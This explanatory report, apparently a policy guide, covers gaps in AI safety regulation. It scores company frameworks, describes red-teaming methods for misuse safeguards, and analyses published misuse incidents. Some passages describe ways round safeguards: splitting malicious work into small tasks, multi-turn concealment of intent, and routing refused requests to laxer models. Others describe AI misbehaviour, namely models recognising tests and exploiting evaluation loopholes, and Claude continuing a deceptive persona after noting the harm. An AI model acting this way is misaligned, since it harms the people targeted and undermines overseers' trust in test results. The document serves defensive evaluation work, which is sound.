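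The frameworks' median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores measure how closely each framework meets an ambitious standard, not what share of the risks it covers. The standard is based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion. Suppose there were two criteria of equal weight. One company scores 75% and 10%, and another scores 25% and 50%. Their averages are 42.5% and 37.5%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 62.5%. Across the 65 actual criteria, the combined score is 54%, three times the median.

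The differences between the four groups are more useful for finding gaps than the total. In governance, the combined score is 75%, but the median is only 20%. Good practices evidently exist but most companies have not adopted them, so a new requirement could borrow the wording of a company that has. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined score is only 39%, so there is less to borrow, and a law might require a finished method that nobody has.

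Several of the weakest results concern misuse. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such a target, a developer could keep a promise to monitor for fraud and still miss nearly every fraudster. No company proved that its safeguards were sufficient for the thresholds it had set, and nine of the 12 scored 10% or less for monitoring for new kinds of risk after release.

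Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. They measured whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn points for defining a danger threshold that was far too high. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

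Companies may also do more or less than they promise. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. xAI published the final framework a month after releasing the model, and removed the thresholds. An analyst who read only the final version would not know they had existed. This is a good reason to keep old versions, and to record what a company promised and what it did in separate columns.

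The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a more recent assessment, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators, but independent experts assign the grades. They gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. These grades don't convert into SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether the median has risen.

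There is evidence that the frameworks have changed in two directions. As legal deadlines approached, all five companies published fuller documents. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The earlier frameworks already contained some such conditions. Anthropic's, for example, allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without equivalent protection. Such a condition belongs beside the score in a coverage table, because it can let the least careful competitor determine how much protection the promise gives.

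Four of the nine companies in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework. SaferAI's median leaves out such companies. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the Seoul commitment but had not published a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI). Counting each of those six as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. Malicious users can choose between models, so the companies without a framework matter at least as much as the ones with a poor one.

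### Measuring attention against vulnerability

Governments' documents are too numerous to read the way SaferAI read frameworks, so Hung and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at MIT, used a language model's classifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had classified their 684 federal documents by 24 risks and 14 sectors. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include proposals as well as enacted laws. The group compared them with the ratings of the 272 experts in the Delphi study to see whether the sectors that experts consider most vulnerable to AI risks receive the most attention.

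For each pair of a risk and a sector, the researchers calculated an "attention divergence":

attention divergence = (v − 1) / 4 − s

Here *v* is the experts' rating of the sector's vulnerability to the risk, from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. The sector share, *s*, is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector's vulnerability at 4, which becomes 0.75, and 20% of the documents mentioning the risk also mention the sector, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A positive number means that the sector's vulnerability to the risk exceeds the attention the documents give it.

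For example, experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention that sector. If the rating were exactly 5, the divergence would be 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

The researchers combine a sector's 24 divergences into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large mismatches extra weight. With only two risks, for example, divergences of 0.1 and 0.9 would give a score of about 0.64, while two divergences of 0.5 would give 0.5, although both pairs average 0.5. Finance and insurance had the largest score of any sector.

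A second measure also accounts for depth of coverage, so that a sector does not get full credit for passing mentions. It replaces *s* with the square root of the product *s* × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). Here *d* is the share of documents that cover the risk and the sector well, out of those that mention both. If *s* is 0.20 and *d* is zero, coverage is about 0.14, and the divergence in the first example rises from 0.55 to 0.61. If *d* is 0.40, coverage is about 0.30 and the divergence falls to 0.45. The two measures are on different scales, so a lower number on the second than on the first does not mean the gap has shrunk. Finance and health care had the highest scores on the second measure.

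These scores help analysts decide where to look, but they don't measure how large a gap is. Nearly every pair has a positive divergence, because experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and few documents mention many sectors at once. A perfect score would require every document on fraud to discuss finance, which is unnecessary. The collection also leaves out most general laws. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated sectors, so the study may find its largest mismatches in the sectors that other laws cover most. An analyst would have to read banking law before concluding anything about the supplier fraud.

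The results on depth are more direct evidence of thin coverage. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well. Competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems, appears in 251 documents, but only 41 cover it well. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for a plan for security weaknesses but set no criteria for judging it, so an official could comply without fixing any of the weaknesses. Even a score of 3 shows only that a document contains detailed measures, because the study did not examine whether they work.

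### Rules written before agents

The man's assistant operates a browser and carries on 40 conversations without him. It is an agent, a system that plans and acts in several steps with little supervision. Existing requirements cover agents poorly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the auditing company Eticas compared eight categories of risk with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks, and graded each match as exact, close or weaker. Privacy and bias each had close matches in at least ten frameworks. For risks from agents, the close matches were mainly in specialised documents, such as a list of security risks for agents from OWASP, a software security organisation. The EU's AI Act and NIST's general risk management framework had only weaker matches, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 had none.

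Their explanation is that laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents came into use in about 18 months, after the drafters had finished or nearly finished. This is plausible, and the federal documents fit the same pattern. Only nine of the 684 mention risks from several agents interacting, and only one covers them well.

Still, Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in finding what ordinary compliance misses. Its mappings also depend on judgement, and it calls them tentative. It records no match for agents in MIT's AI Risk Repository, although the repository's taxonomy includes a category for multi-agent risks. A blank cell in someone else's table is therefore worth checking against the original document, which takes a few minutes in this case.

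A law with a weak match may still apply to agents, because a general duty to manage serious risks covers them as well as chatbots. But the older rules tend to lack requirements specific to the way agents cause harm, such as a limit on how many outside parties an agent may contact before a person has to check its actions. In the supplier fraud, that limit would matter more than another rule about the content of emails.

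### Powers that a list of risks leaves out

British legislators instead drew their list of gaps from hearings with developers, former employees and others. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, in November 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses that the committee found.

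One gap is that nobody has defined unacceptable harms or the thresholds for them. Four gaps concern information: the state has no legal power to access models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, high-risk systems can be deployed without a safety assessment, and incidents and near misses don't have to be reported. Three concern control: the committee found too few controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment, no power to halt unsafe development or deployment, and insufficient safeguards for models whose release is irreversible. The other two are inadequate liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

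All ten affect every risk at once, rather than being particular misuses such as fraud or a biological attack, so a table with one risk per row could easily miss most of them. If no regulator can see a model or stop its release, rules on biological weapons and fraud both depend on the developer's goodwill. It therefore makes sense to add a few rows for powers, covering who may inspect the model, who must be told about an incident, and who can order a company to stop.

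Hearings are useful for finding such problems, since former employees can describe pressures that no framework mentions. They are less useful for measuring them, because a committee chooses its witnesses and a list of ten weaknesses doesn't show which one allows the most harm. But the central finding, which doesn't depend on anyone's recollection, is that the AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and that its access to models relies on voluntary cooperation, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also found in September.

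The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and block deployment. The government's announcement later that month was more cautious. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The announcement belongs in the proposals column of a coverage table, because a developer could still decline the institute's help without breaking any rule.

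## Red-teaming to find what the safeguards miss

A coverage table lists the safeguards for each risk and estimates of how strong they are. Red-teaming shows whether those estimates are right. In the supplier fraud, for example, testers who play the fraudster can measure how weak the developer's safeguards are, and they may also get the money in a way that nobody listed in the table.

A red team looking for gaps should keep testing after its first success. One serious failure may be enough to delay a release, but to find gaps, the testers need to know where each attempt got through, whether any rule forbade the result, and what would have stopped it.

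UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan to reassess them, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute wrote these for developers who want to show that their safeguards work, but the steps can also help find gaps. For instance, a developer that cannot state what its safeguards must achieve has a gap even before any testing.

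### Turning a usage rule into a testable requirement

Developers' usage policies tell users what they may not do. UK AISI gives the example of a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks. A red team cannot test this rule, because only users can break it. UK AISI therefore recommends rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. A successful attempt then shows that the developer has not met the requirement.

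UK AISI also advises developers to state which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming. No safeguard stops every attacker forever, so without these stated limits, testers would eventually find a failure, and the developer could always dismiss it as unrealistic.

In the supplier fraud, the usage rule might be "users may not use the assistant to commit fraud". That is too broad to test. Because the lie shows up only across the man's conversations, a testable requirement could apply to the whole account:

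*If one account writes on behalf of several suppliers that have all moved to the same bank account, the developer's safeguards must stop it before a third firm receives a message.*

The developer would add that this covers one person with no programming skills, who has an ordinary paid account and up to two weeks. It would also state its assumption that the model runs on the developer's own computers. Testers would then know who to imitate, what counts as success and when to stop.

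This requirement is much narrower than the usage rule. A fraudster who writes to only two firms breaks the rule, but that doesn't mean the safeguard has failed. The analyst should list that case as uncovered, so that nobody mistakes the narrow requirement for protection against all fraud.

The developer also needs to require that the safeguard let honest users' messages through, such as those from a real supplier that changes banks and writes to 40 customers in one afternoon. Without this requirement, the developer could pass every test by blocking all messages about bank details.

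### Describing the safeguards and every way in

UK AISI groups the safeguards in a developer's plan by function. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as account checks, stop threat actors from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, for example through a procedure for updating a classifier after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Maintenance safeguards are easy to forget. A red team can test them by reporting a weakness through the normal channel and timing the repair.

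UK AISI's process doesn't cover protections against model theft, so those need a separate test. UK AISI also accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them.

The description should list every route to the model, because a safeguard may be missing from one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's models through a route on which a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. The same setting switched off the logging, so nobody could find the flagged exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. A red team that attacked only the public product would have correctly reported how well the classifiers worked there, but would have missed this gap.

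### Choosing the testers and the task

UK AISI's third step is to gather evidence. Besides red-teaming, developers can run a model on existing sets of test prompts or have other AI systems attack it automatically. Fixed sets of prompts are easy to run and repeat, but they become less useful as models improve. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HELM Safety, a collection of such tests, and found that the average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of its datasets. A test like that may still catch a badly broken model, but it does little to show which of two good models is weaker, and it cannot find a new way around either model's safeguards.

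#### Targeted or open-ended

A targeted exercise tests one stated requirement. It produces a success rate that the developer can compare between models and over time, and a clean result has a definite meaning. An open-ended exercise can find harm that nobody has written a requirement for. A team looking for gaps needs both, and it makes sense to do the open-ended work first. If the testers spend the first week exploring, they can spend the second measuring how reliably they can reproduce what they found.

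#### In-house or outside testers

A developer's own staff know how the safeguards work, can see the logs and can start testing long before a release. Outsiders are less likely to share the staff's assumptions and have less reason to hope for a good result.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares the company's own automated red-teaming system with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The bounties ran between April and September 2026 and targeted the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic tested both methods on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Across the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks to months. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that Anthropic had set this goal in February with only moderate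 confidence of reaching it.

The result is impressive, but Anthropic judged it itself and has so far given only a summary. Anthropic also chose the eight questions in advance, so the comparison measures how well each side breaks a known rule and gives little evidence about which is better at noticing that a rule is missing. An in-house system seems a good choice for repeatedly testing how strong the safeguards are, with outsiders spending more of their time on open-ended work.

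Outside evaluators can do more when the company gives them more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how evaluations go wrong, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. With employee-like access, an evaluator could look for an unprotected route like the contractors'. Still, a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so both sides should agree before the work begins on what the evaluator may publish.

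#### Domain experts or the public

Experts can judge whether an answer would help a criminal. A layperson may mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a short answer that contains the one detail a criminal was missing. Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to design the tests in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, which cover romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft.

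A large group from the public, such as the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, will try attacks that five specialists would never think of. For the supplier fraud, it would be sensible to let many people attack the assistant and then have a fraud investigator and a bookkeeper judge which results would have fooled a real firm.

#### Access and time

Testers with only an ordinary account see what an ordinary fraudster sees. If the developer explains how the safeguards work, or switches some off, the testers can find weaknesses in days that might take a patient attacker months. But a weakness that took inside knowledge to find may be hard for outsiders to discover, so the record should state what access the testers had for each finding.

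The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a test result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a test of how well a Google DeepMind model could do AI research. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, but the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. This test measured ability, but the number of attempts also matters when testing safeguards, because a fraudster who gets a refusal can try again. A red team that allows only one attempt per idea will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

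#### One safeguard or the whole system

Red-teamers can test one safeguard at a time to find which one fails, or test the whole system to find whether harm gets through. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results. They found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Some of the safeguards outside the models were off during these tests, so the findings show a weakness in the models, but a filter in the finished product might still have blocked the answer.

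The tools that a product gives its model can also affect how well the safeguards work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports on pilot tests in which the model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic saw kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when the model only exchanged text, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in such settings. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the previous model, Opus 4.5, had the same problem in some of these settings. The supplier fraud depends on an assistant that operates a browser, so a text-only test could make the assistant look more likely to refuse than it is.

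Testing a whole system can also cause real harm. If testers give an agent a browser and ask it to defraud suppliers' customers, it may write to a real bookkeeper. Testers should use invented firms on a closed network and watch the agent while it works. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, and that it now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection.

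### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

A common kind of safety test sends the model one prompt and checks whether it refuses. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), citing reviews of existing tests, reports that most tests judge individual responses to prompts chosen by researchers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations from the company's own experience, criticises both testing with a single prompt and counting refusals.

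Tests that use single prompts miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives Anthropic's example of a user who seeks help with a romance scam over several messages. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore grades the whole conversation and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Averaging the grades for each answer would hide such a failure, because a model that gave 19 good answers and then one that made the scam work would still score 95%.

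To run such tests in large numbers, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user. This second model reacts to what the tested model says, so the conversation can go differently each time. With a fixed script, the next message arrives even if the last answer has made it pointless. But an AI model may be a less inventive fraudster than a person, so human testers should still run some of the conversations.

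Refusal rates are also misleading because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but turn away people who need support. A model should likewise explain how a company can defend itself against a cyberattack but withhold instructions for carrying one out. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often the model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

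*RefusalBench*, an online comparison of how models respond to questions about biological research, shows how much the second measure can add. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, so on that measure they look about equally safe. On harmless prompts, their refusal rates ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The comparison combines the two measures by subtracting one rate from the other:

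discrimination = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

If two models both refuse 97% of dangerous prompts, but one refuses 3% of harmless prompts and the other refuses 91%, they score 0.94 and 0.06. The second model hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of request. It may still be hard to misuse, but people with honest questions will probably leave for another model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

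Refusal tests also don't cover requests that sound innocent, such as those for research at the start of the supplier fraud. The assistant could refuse every openly fraudulent request in a test and still do most of that research.

Testers outside Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models, have found similar problems. After its fraud tests, UK AISI concluded that current text-based models give criminals only limited practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more. It also warned that determined users can hide their intent over several turns. The tests covered only text, so they did not measure how much a cloned voice or faked video would add.

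Single prompts are still useful because a team can run thousands of them in the time a few long conversations take. They are good for covering many topics and for checking that an old weakness has not come back. Long interactions are worth the extra time when the threat model has several steps, as most fraud does.

### Sorting the findings

Before sorting a finding, the team should reproduce it and ask an expert whether the result would help someone do harm. The team should also count distinct weaknesses rather than successful attempts, so 50 attempts that succeeded because the same classifier ignored the same kind of message count as one gap.

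The next question is whether any requirement forbade the result. If one did, and the result got through anyway, the safeguard is probably too weak. If the result is harmful and no rule forbids it, a requirement may be missing. These examples from a test of the supplier fraud also include the two other kinds of gap:

| What the testers found | Likely gap | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One account wrote to ten firms for ten invented suppliers, and nothing stopped it | Strength | Whether the safeguard was running |
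| The assistant compiled profiles of bookkeepers' families, and no company rule forbids this | Missing requirement | Whether privacy law already covers it |
| The fraud worked on a downloaded model, but the rule covers only models that the developer runs | Reach | Whether another safeguard, such as the bank's, still applies |
| The developer had switched off a safeguard that its own policy requires | Enforcement | Who should have noticed |

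The check in the last column can change the answer. If the safeguard in the first row was not running, the test did not measure its strength, and the problem is that somebody turned it off or never turned it on. If a privacy law forbids the profiles in the second row but binds only the fraudster, there may still be room for a requirement on the developer.

Some findings point to a bad rule. Suppose a tester gets the assistant to write a fake invoice for a course that teaches bookkeepers to spot fraud. The usage policy may forbid this, but stopping it would do more harm than good, so the developer should probably narrow the rule rather than strengthen the safeguard.

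For each finding, the record should include the testers' skills, the hours they spent and any money they needed, because these details later help estimate the residual risk. The same method works for safeguards outside the model, such as DNA order screening.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

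(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true success rate were 1%, a team would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with roughly 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, and a large service could easily receive that many attempts. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

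Testers can easily count too many attempts. If they hold 20 conversations of 15 messages each, they collect 300 responses, but the responses within a conversation depend on each other. For a fraud that takes a whole conversation, they have made only 20 attempts, so the bound is about 15%.

#### Why real adversaries break the rule

The calculation also requires the attempts to be representative of what attackers will do. Attackers learn from each failure, concentrate on whatever looks weakest, and share what works. Once somebody publishes a reliable method, the success rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%, even if the 300 attempts were a fair sample of what people were trying at the time. The team may also learn little more from 300 rewordings of one idea than from a single attempt.

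The bound can also be too pessimistic. A developer may close a real fraudster's account after five suspicious requests, whereas testers often continue past that point. But the fraudster may open another account, so the developer would need evidence that its bans last before counting them as protection. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because they keep adapting.

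The 3/*n* rule is therefore most useful as a check on overconfidence. Even under ideal conditions, 300 failed attempts leave open a success rate as high as 1%, so a developer has no basis for claiming that they show a lower one.

#### When the grader is wrong

A clean result may also mean that the grader missed successful attacks. Developers often use an AI model to judge whether answers are harmful, because there are too many for people to read. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small graders, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that they can mistake harmful answers for evasive ones. Such a grader can agree with a much larger model on nearly four fifths of responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. When most responses are refusals, a grader can reach high agreement just by recognising those. In one set of responses, small graders gave a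 success rate of 0.0%, while larger models and human annotators found many harmful answers.

If a grader detects only a share *s* of the real successes, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). With 300 attempts and a grader that detects one success in 20, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.05), or 20%, compared with 1% if the grader detected every success.

*The Missing Compliance Class* proposes reporting how many responses received each label, which takes little extra work. If a grader has never used the label for a harmful answer, someone should read a sample of the responses. Testers can also mix in answers they know are harmful and count how many the grader catches. Anthropic recommends comparing AI graders' ratings with those of human experts, since a grader may, for example, rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

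#### When the model recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models are increasingly recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing any number of trials would not show that it behaves well outside them.

Evidence is mixed on how models' reasoning about being tested affects the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that did a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But the study looked at whether models obey warnings, and the result may not hold for requests from a determined fraudster. Testers can reduce the problem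 by making the invented firms and documents realistic, and by checking the results against what happens after release.

### Testing again and deciding

UK AISI's fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because safeguards that were strong enough at release may fail when new jailbreaks appear. Retesting on fixed dates is a useful minimum, but some changes should trigger a new test immediately. If the assistant gains the ability to send email by itself, the old results for the supplier fraud no longer apply. The same is true when the developer replaces a classifier or adds a new way to access the model. The team can automatically rerun its earlier successful attacks each time, but it also needs people to look for new ones, or it will only learn whether the developer has fixed the old problems.

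The last step is to decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. UK AISI recommends letting relevant outsiders criticise this justification and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind such claims. For the supplier fraud, the developer would have to defend several assumptions, including that the testers were about as skilled as real fraudsters, that the grader noticed their successes and that nobody could get around the limit by opening several accounts. Critics can then challenge specific assumptions, and any that the developer cannot defend suggest further tests.

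Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Suppose each of the 300 attempts at the supplier fraud was a whole fraud run from an ordinary account, and no message ever reached a third firm. This result supports a claim only about the kind of person the testers imitated, using that version of the assistant. The team never tested frauds against one or two firms, so they can't conclude that the assistant is safe from fraud.

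Whether the result is good enough depends on the developer's risk tolerance. If the developer has said it will accept a success rate of 2%, the 300 clean attempts may suffice, provided that the assumptions hold. If it has said 0.1%, they are too few to show whether the safeguard meets the requirement. A developer can still act on an uncertain result. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

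## Learning from misuse and incidents

Real incidents can reveal gaps that red-teaming misses. The analyst has to trace each incident to its cause to find out whether a rule was missing, too weak or ignored.

### How to trace an incident

The analyst starts with a timeline that lists, for each step, what the person or model did, which safeguard should have stopped it, and whether that safeguard was running. The timeline should begin with the first sign of trouble, which may come weeks before any harm, and include who noticed it and what they did about it.

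The next step is to list the requirements that applied at the time, including the company's internal procedures but not any policy as rewritten afterwards. Rules for users belong in a separate list, because nearly all misuse breaks a usage policy, which doesn't show what the developer was required to do.

The analyst can then ask four questions:

1. Did any rule require somebody to prevent this? If not, a requirement is missing.
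2. Did the rule cover this actor, model and stage? If not, there is a reach gap.
3. Did the responsible organisation follow the rule? If not, there is an enforcement gap.
4. If it did, why did the harm still happen? Either the safeguard or the rule itself was too weak.

It makes sense to ask about compliance before strength, because an incident reveals little about how strong a rule is if nobody followed it.

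Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one that resembles the supplier fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but AI personas outnumbered real people by about three to one. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to continue once they had used up their messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls to convince suspicious users that the apps were genuine.

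The usage policy forbade all this, but it was up to the studio to comply. Anthropic's own safeguards had little sign of misuse to detect, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but continued anyway.

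The case therefore shows two gaps. Claude's failure to act on harm it had identified is a strength gap, which better training might fix. But a stricter filter would have found nothing in most of the conversations. To detect the misuse, Anthropic would have had to compare accounts, most of which belonged to networks that resell access to AI models. If no rule requires developers to do this, a requirement is missing, as the matrix for the supplier fraud also suggested.

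### What Anthropic's safeguards caught and missed

The report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly using a model's answers to train a competing one). Only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about the safeguards on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

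Anthropic is fairly open about what got through:

| Case | What the safeguards stopped | What got through | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Many requests | Help with guidance software | Banned accounts; later launched new weapons classifiers |
| Malware developer in Iran | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Some of the work, once divided into small tasks | Banned accounts; used the findings in its safeguards |
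| Surveillance units in Iran | Open requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests to build surveillance software | Banned 16 accounts; updated its detection |
| Security offices in China | A request for a report on suppressing dissent | Advice naming ten private citizens as targets, after the user asked again | Banned accounts; began work on new safeguards and training |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | No refusals reported | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Banned the account; added detection |

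In several of these cases, Claude refused requests that stated a harmful purpose, but it helped with parts of the same project that looked like ordinary programming. Refusal tests tend to miss this weakness.

Anthropic's changes are harder to judge. It usually reports that it banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, but it seldom describes the improvements or shows that they work. The new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development are among the more specific changes. Until somebody reruns the old requests against the new safeguards, an analyst should record the change as real but its effect as unknown.

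A ban can also come too late. The surveillance platform in Mali runs local models on local computers, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but not the surveillance. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. It had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The timeline should show how long each user had access before the ban and what they could keep using after it.

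The six conventional-weapons cases (three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen) also suggest a missing requirement. Ordinary rockets and drones tend to fall outside the main risks in company frameworks. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons development, but that is again a rule for users.

The new classifiers probably address only part of this gap. In four of the cases, people developed software for weapons or targeting, and in the other two they gathered intelligence or bought goods. A Russian buyer, for example, asked Claude for help with price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. A classifier designed to detect explosives would be unlikely to block a price enquiry. Anthropic acknowledges that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane.

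### When dangerous research looks legitimate

The five biological cases are the hardest to judge, because the users were working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries. Research on vaccines and research on weapons overlap, and even the scientists may not know how their employer will use the results. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

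In two cases, the classifiers blocked the requests they were meant to block, but the researchers still found help elsewhere. One case began when a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. This is a reach gap, since Anthropic's classifier does not cover another company's model.

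The other case involved bird flu. Classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest ones, which had looser safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help, which is plausible for older models, although Anthropic is judging its own product. The case shows that a safeguard on a new model doesn't remove the risk from an old one that remains available.

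In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. One user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, so they were working as intended. A red team testing them against that goal might have passed them. The gap was that the goal didn't cover experts working on something new.

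Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. A scientist doing the same work in a country it does serve would not have broken that rule, so it would be a mistake to count the rule as protection against dangerous research.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot permit all the beneficial work in such fields while preventing the harmful work, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, check their accounts and institutions, and store enough data to detect misuse. But such checks would not have settled the bird flu case, where the researcher worked at a credible institution. Vetting can establish who is asking and perhaps whether anyone supervises the laboratory, but not what a government will later do with the results. It may also exclude honest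 scientists at little-known institutions.

### Breaches by models under test

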